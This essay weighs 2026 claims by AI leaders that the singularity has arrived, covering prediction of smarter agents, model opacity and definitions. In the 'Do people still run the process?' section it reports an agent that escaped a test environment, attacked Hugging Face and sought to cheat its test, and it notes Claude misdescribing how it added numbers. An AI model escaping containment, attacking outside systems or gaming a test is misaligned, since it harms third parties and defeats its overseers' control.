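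Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's choices, then tried new positions based on the same concepts, and all four did better than before. Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that humans don't yet have, but that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

The study tested only four players. If each had been as likely to do worse as better, all four would still have improved one time in sixteen (0.5⁴ ≈ 6%), and practice alone may have helped. The method also selected concepts that a weaker player could learn, so it would probably have filtered out anything humans can't understand before the grandmasters saw it. The study shows that people can understand some of what a superhuman machine discovers, but it can't show that they could understand all of it.

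In March 2026, Tao expected that solving a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a link between areas that nobody had connected before. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. It is therefore built mostly from ideas that people invented, even if no one person has known all of them.

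Cognitive closure, the idea that some things are permanently beyond human understanding, remains untested. It is hard to see what a decisive test would be, because people who fail to understand something for ten years might still succeed in the eleventh. The strongest evidence would be a result that AI systems kept using successfully but that several generations of specialists couldn't grasp, even with AI tutors.

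### Predicting a smarter agent

Vinge came across the problem of prediction as a novelist. He submitted a story about a mind with superhuman intelligence to the magazine editor John W. Campbell, who replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A character's ideas have to come from the author, so an author who could think of everything a superhuman character would think of would have to be superhuman too.

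Writers can, to some extent, fake a character smarter than themselves. A novelist can spend a month on a plan that her character invents in a second, and she can design the problem to fit a solution she already has. These methods work for a mind that is merely fast, but not for one that has kinds of ideas no human would have.

In blog posts from 2008, Yudkowsky argued that people can predict a good deal about an agent smarter than they are. He couldn't say which moves Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, would make against a weaker opponent, because he would have to be as good at chess as Kasparov to do that. But he could confidently predict that Kasparov would win.

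To show that this is a real prediction, Yudkowsky imagined an imitator who chooses each move at random, according to Yudkowsky's own estimates of what Kasparov might do. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that Kasparov will move a certain knight, the imitator moves it 30% of the time. Yudkowsky is then just as uncertain about each of the imitator's moves as he is about each of Kasparov's, yet he would expect Kasparov to win and the imitator to lose. Knowing that an agent is skilled lets him predict the outcome of the game without being able to predict the moves that lead to it.

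That kind of prediction depends on knowing the agent's goal. Kasparov wants to win, and the rules of chess define winning. If nobody knows an advanced AI's goal, people can predict only that it will probably achieve that goal, and this gives them little help in deciding whether to turn the AI on.

Yampolskiy claims that knowing a smarter agent's goal isn't enough to predict its specific actions. If a person could always predict what the agent would do, she could make the same decisions herself and would be as intelligent as the agent, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter. This rules out predicting every action, but people can still predict many of them. For example, a chess beginner knows that Kasparov will usually take an undefended queen. People could also use one AI to predict another.

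Experts have also been bad at predicting what AI will be able to do, which is a separate problem from predicting a smarter agent's moves. According to Zador, Tao said on a podcast in October 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis was still out of AI's reach, and predicted that people working with AI might make more progress on it around 2050. Alpöge announced the proof five weeks after the podcast. Tao was forecasting the progress of a technology, which people often got wrong long before AI.

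People already can't fully predict what some machines will do. Since the 1990s, chess programs have made moves that the best players can't foresee, though people can still predict who will win. Nobody has been able to test how well people could predict an agent that is smarter than them at everything and chooses its own goals.

### Seeing how the machine got there

Opacity is the least dramatic of the five claims and the most clearly true. Developers can look at every parameter of a language model, but usually can't tell from them how it reached a particular answer. Asking the model doesn't settle the matter either. In "Tracing the thoughts of a large language model" (2025), Anthropic researchers examined how Claude adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked Claude how it had found the answer, it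 instead described the school method of carrying the one.

Opacity isn't a sign of runaway progress, since small neural networks were already hard to interpret decades ago. People can also understand a machine's answer without knowing how the machine found it. An undergraduate could learn a one-page proof in an afternoon even if nobody could reconstruct the process that produced it. The Riemann proof is almost the opposite case, since people can inspect any step but there are too many steps to follow.

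An earlier result on the zeta function, which Anthropic published in August 2026, was easier for people to understand. Claude had been asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis and found this other result along the way. It wrote a paper on its findings and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. Anthropic reports that Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then studied the work to understand the new results and how they related to earlier ones.

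AI can also help people understand a human proof better than they had alone. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in the argument.

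Whether AI explanations will let people catch up depends on how good the explanations are. Tao complains that AI-written mathematics often spends pages on trivial steps and hurries through the new ideas. He also worries about text so smooth that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. When human authors struggle with a lemma, their writing becomes awkward or unusually careful, so readers know where to slow down. As a young mathematician, Tao struggled through a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, filling the margins with frustrated notes, and came to understand how Bourgain thought.

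## Has the singularity already begun, as some AI leaders say?

By most definitions, the singularity hasn't begun. If "singularity" only means that AI drives change faster than people can keep up with, it has begun in at least one field, mathematics. The company leaders who announced it in 2026 mostly meant something like this, or didn't say what they meant.

### Altman on both sides of the line

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has at different times placed the singularity in the past, the present and the future. In January 2025 he posted "near the singularity; unclear which side". That June, he wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." His reasons were that AI was already smarter than people in many ways, that scientists reported being two or three times as productive with it, and that researchers were using it to build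 better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems that can work out new insights, and AI systems did so in mathematics that year.

In an interview released on 25 July 2026 by the podcast *Relentless*, Sam Altman said "We're now, like, in the singularity". According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he described it as the moment he and his colleagues used to talk about, not very seriously, over lunch.

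Then, in a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said that people in San Francisco were right that "we are on the eve of the singularity". Taken literally, this contradicts his July statement that the singularity had already arrived. Neither *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) nor *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports any explanation from him.

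Altman was clearly no less impressed by AI in the December interview. He expected the next models to invent things that had been impossible, perhaps including nanobots and space elevators. He also asked how people are supposed to live through the singularity "now that AI can do discovery at this incredible rate", as if it had already started. Most likely, he uses the word loosely and his emphasis shifted. In July he was talking about a period he had waited for all his life, and in December about models "much smarter than people".

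The December version is closer to Vinge's. Altman wanted limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, so that people can "still understand and make good predictions about the future". He said that his confidence in full recursive self-improvement going well for people was "not super-high". He thought the limits needn't be permanent because people will get smarter too, which is closer to Kurzweil's view. Wanting limits fits badly with his 2025 metaphor of an event horizon, because nothing that has crossed one can turn back or stop falling.

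### Musk and Hassabis

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said in January 2026 that "we have entered the technological singularity". LaPresse (2026) quotes him calling it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". By the end of the month he had made a weaker claim. Fortune (2026) reported that he saw "Just the very early stages of the singularity" in Moltbook, a newly popular social network on which AI agents post messages to one another. In late July he wrote that AI was "already superhuman at many things" and that "We are in the Singularity". He went further in a November post, reproduced by Mark (2026) in *Elon Musk*, and said that superintelligence had arrived.

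The July premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, since pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades. The November claim doesn't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which includes scientific creativity, because public models were still poor at open-ended research that month. Musk's record doesn't support his claim either. In 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, by 2025, and when 2025 ended without it he moved the date to 2026 (Electrek, 2026).

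Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, was more cautious. He closed Google's developer conference on 19 May by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". A few hours later he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he interprets the word as "the era that we're in". He felt that it was beginning that year, because agents and coding tools had started to work properly and AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics.

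These are sensible observations, but the definition makes the claim impossible to refute, since everyone always lives in their own era. It also fits poorly with the image of foothills, which come before the mountain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "the AI exponential", which commits him only to a growth curve.

### Stripe's date

Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, gave the most precise date. In a letter to investors on 19 August, Stripe (2026) announced that the singularity had begun on 1 January. The Collisons called the term "fuzzy" and said they had simply seen "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as a huge increase in the rate at which people start companies. They were already using the date in the spring, when Patrick Collison counted "day 120" of the singularity, which would be 30 April, in Stripe's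 *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, recorded at a company event.

Stripe told Kahn that the number of people using its Atlas service to set up a Delaware corporation had more than doubled. It also said that new sign-ups had risen 50% in a year, and that the median new business had earned 50% more than the previous year's had at the same stage.

Some of this growth may reflect Stripe's customer base more than the economy. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), 88% of the 50 companies on *Forbes* magazine's AI list build on Stripe's platform, and the Collisons acknowledge that innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe. Kahn also cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of US census data, which found that one-person firms had increased by 20% since 2025 while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. That change is real, and AI tools probably explain a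 good part of it. But US business applications also rose by about 24% in 2020, during the pandemic, so a surge in new businesses doesn't by itself show that a singularity has begun.

The *Financial Times* blog Alphaville objected in *the silicon god delusion* that the Collisons discuss the singularity only in terms of company formation, and that AI's effects on national productivity and employment are still barely visible. Of the meanings Sandberg listed, the Collisons' is closest to a phase transition, and they do call it a "phase change". A year with many more one-person firms could be the start of such a transition, but the increase could also have no wider significance.

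Their long-term hope could come true without a singularity. They ask investors to imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars a year, about ten times today's, but give no date for it. At ordinary growth of 3% a year, the economy would reach that size in about 78 years (1.03⁷⁸ ≈ 10).

### Clark's lecture to the IMF

Jack Clark of Anthropic made the fullest case. In a lecture on 17 October at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok, he told economists that "The singularity is here". He defines the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that humans find it hard to keep up, and he thinks 2026 brought convincing evidence that this had begun (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*).

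He started from the finding that ideas are getting harder to find, and argued that AI could reverse the trend because it can do some of the researchers' work. His examples came from several fields:

- In mathematics, AI had proposed solutions to long-standing problems, and in many cases supplied the core insight.
- Biologists had used it to design viruses from scratch and to find drug candidates, some of which are now in trials.
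- AI systems could increasingly operate laboratory equipment remotely without human help.

He stressed that much the same technology was behind all of them. He described a future in which one human scientist leads hundreds or thousands of AI scientists. The world has about ten million researchers today, and he expected there could be a billion virtual ones, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026).

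Clark's evidence is good, but it supports a weaker claim than the one he made. He called the examples "the first signs" that AI may be capable of science at the frontier, and he expected science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years". If the singularity means faster science, he announced the start of something he mostly still expects to happen. Drug development shows why the wider speedup could be slow to arrive. Sanders mentions a drug created with generative AI that reached its first patient in a new trial in September. However quickly the AI found the molecule, the trial is expected to enroll 320 patients and last 52 weeks.

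Clark also quoted Vinge's 1993 definition. Vinge thought greater-than-human intelligence would drive the change, but most of Clark's examples are of people getting much more done with AI. Clark doesn't think machines design their own successors yet, and in a conversation recorded by Wisdom of Crowds, he gives 2028 as the date for this if pressed. By his dates, the singularity began about two years before the step that Good thought would set off the intelligence explosion.

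### A curve in place of a break

Good and Vinge both described a break in which machines pass humans and what follows is different in kind. Several of the people announcing the singularity instead describe a gradual climb. Altman wrote in 2025 that "the singularity happens bit by bit" along "one smooth curve", and in July he spoke of "one crazy exponential". Clark and Musk have both talked about the singularity's early stages.

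*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts Altman's gradual singularity with an "unmistakable break" in Kurzweil's version. The contrast is useful, but the idea of a break comes from Vinge, and Kurzweil's own curves are smooth.

A smooth exponential has no point where a singularity could begin, for the same reason that it has no "knee". Altman himself wrote that the curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Saying we are "past", "in" or "on the eve of" the singularity therefore fits the curve equally well, which may be why he has been able to say all three. Quiroz-Gutierrez similarly notes that people could treat each new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

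The gradualists can reasonably reply that a real runaway would also look gradual at first. In the simple growth model, a process that reaches infinity after two years is only slightly ahead of ordinary exponential growth after six months. Clark may be right that these are the early stages, but he can't know it yet.

### Do people still run the process?

Just before the July statements, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get material that would help it cheat on the test. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing control of an AI would be one part of the singularity. The other part would be an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, and "that didn't happen at all". The agent was pursuing a task people had given it, and OpenAI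 was able to shut it down.

Jackson is right about the incident, but his standard is stricter than most definitions. Good's machine could take its goals from people, and Good hoped it would be docile. A system could also escape human control while pursuing exactly the goal someone typed in, as this agent briefly did.

A simpler objection is that people still direct AI research. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported in August that the industry had not achieved full recursive self-improvement, because humans still select research goals, validate results and oversee the computing infrastructure. This was still true in December. The intelligence explosion Good described, in which machines do the designing, has therefore not begun. Clark's claim could still hold, because science could become too fast to follow while people still choose the questions.

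Salvaggio doubts whether gains on checkable tasks will spread to other tasks, and he applies this doubt to METR's estimate, which comes from tests with automatic checks. He grants that training on such tasks explains the gains but doesn't diminish them. But he adds that a swarm of agents is made up of copies with the same training, and that a loop needs varied input to keep improving.

The autumn's results fit his pattern. AI went furthest beyond human experts in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, so its success there is weaker evidence about science in general. This is less reassuring about AI R&D, because much of that work is code, which computers can also test.

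In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus goes through several definitions of the singularity and finds that AI meets none of them. He complains that the executives never say what they mean by the term, and argues that people could still switch the systems off and that greed is the main reason they don't. By his count, current AI can do at most two of ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should manage. He considers Hassabis's "foothills" the safer claim. His observation that companies which cut staff because of AI are quietly rehiring is weaker evidence, because it shows that they overestimated AI but not much about whether AI research is accelerating. He also wrote in the summer, before the mathematical results that most surprised the field.

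### Human choices and old prophecies

Some critics object to the idea itself. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that technology doesn't create itself, and that treating it as an autonomous process takes power and dignity away from people. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought talk of superhuman machines distracted people from a more immediate danger. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he warned that people will overestimate how much their tools understand and give them authority too early.

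Both had a point about language. "We are in the singularity" suggests that no one is in control, yet the speakers' own companies decide when to start a training run and when to release a model. Altman implicitly accepted this when he called for limits, which only make sense if people can still choose. But a process made of human choices can still get out of control. Each company might prefer to slow down but keep going because its rivals do. Dennett's warning would also need revising if the tools became competent, because handing over authority would then be less of a mistake at the time but much harder to undo.

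Others see the singularity as a version of an old religious story. The philosopher John Gray has compared it to apocalyptic myths in which a great event is about to interrupt history. In his book *Virtual Immortality*, the religion scholar Oliver Krüger places Kurzweil's hopes for humanity's artificial successors in a longer tradition of religious and philosophical thought. The Collisons seem aware of the resemblance, since they distance themselves from "millenarian forecasts".

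The resemblance may explain why the idea appeals to people, but it doesn't make the idea false. Warnings about nuclear war also describe a sudden end to the world we know, and they rest on physics. The history of prophecy is more useful for showing what can go wrong. When the preacher William Miller's prediction that Christ would return in 1844 failed, some of his followers decided that the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could see it. The claim that the singularity has arrived while daily life goes on as before invites the same suspicion. Those who make the claim can answer that suspicion by saying in advance what would show that the singularity has not arrived.

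### The people announcing it sell AI

Every leader quoted here has a commercial interest in AI. Musk made his January statement as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round, and Electrek saw his later claims about Tesla as an attempt to associate a struggling carmaker with the excitement over AI. Hassabis made his remark while closing a product launch. The Collisons were explaining to shareholders why Stripe was making its largest acquisition, the purchase of OpenRouter, which connects developers to AI models. *Forbes* put Clark's fortune at $15.5 billion, and a month after his lecture Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion.

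The leaders' financial interest is a good reason to give their word little weight, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A company that sells a working vaccine also profits from saying that it works. The people with the most to gain are also the first to see unreleased models. Clark, at least, is open about the conflict and describes himself as both a narrator of events in AI and one of the people causing them. Altman has called for limits that would restrict his own product, though limits agreed among the leading companies might also protect them from newcomers.

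The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and METR's tests of public models are evidence that doesn't depend on what AI leaders say. Stripe's figures and Anthropic's count of its own code are harder for outsiders to check.

### The definitions and the facts of late 2026

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Machines surpass people at every intellectual activity and design still better machines (Good) | Not met | People set the goals, and public models are still poor at open-ended research |
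| AI helps to improve AI, and the gains feed back (a weaker form of Good's idea) | Partly met | AI is probably speeding up its own development, but nobody has shown that the loop can sustain itself |
| Greater-than-human intelligence makes people's models of the world useless (Vinge) | Not met | AI exceeds people in some fields, and most human expectations about the world still hold |
| Change transforms human life irreversibly as people merge with machines (Kurzweil) | Not met | The merger has not happened, and Kurzweil expects it around 2045 |
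| Technological growth accelerates beyond human control (Wikipedia, 2026) | Not met | Progress has sped up in places, but companies can still stop training and shut models down |
| AI drives change faster than humans can keep up (Clark, *Fortune*) | Partly met | True of mathematics; not shown for sciences that depend on slow experiments |
| A shift to a new form of organisation (closest to the Collisons' claim) | Cannot be tested yet | One year of business data can't distinguish a lasting shift from a surge |
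| "The era that we're in" (Hassabis), or a stretch of a smooth curve (Altman) | Cannot be tested | No observation would count against it |

The verdict on Vinge is the most open to dispute. Number theorists had to discard a model of the world in November, when a proof that Tao had thought was decades away appeared within weeks. But Vinge meant human affairs in general, and a bank or a hospital could still plan for 2027 in much the usual way, though with less confidence than before.

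The verdicts on Good and Vinge also depend mostly on publicly available models. Companies test stronger models before releasing them, so a laboratory could have one that would change either verdict some time before anyone outside found out.
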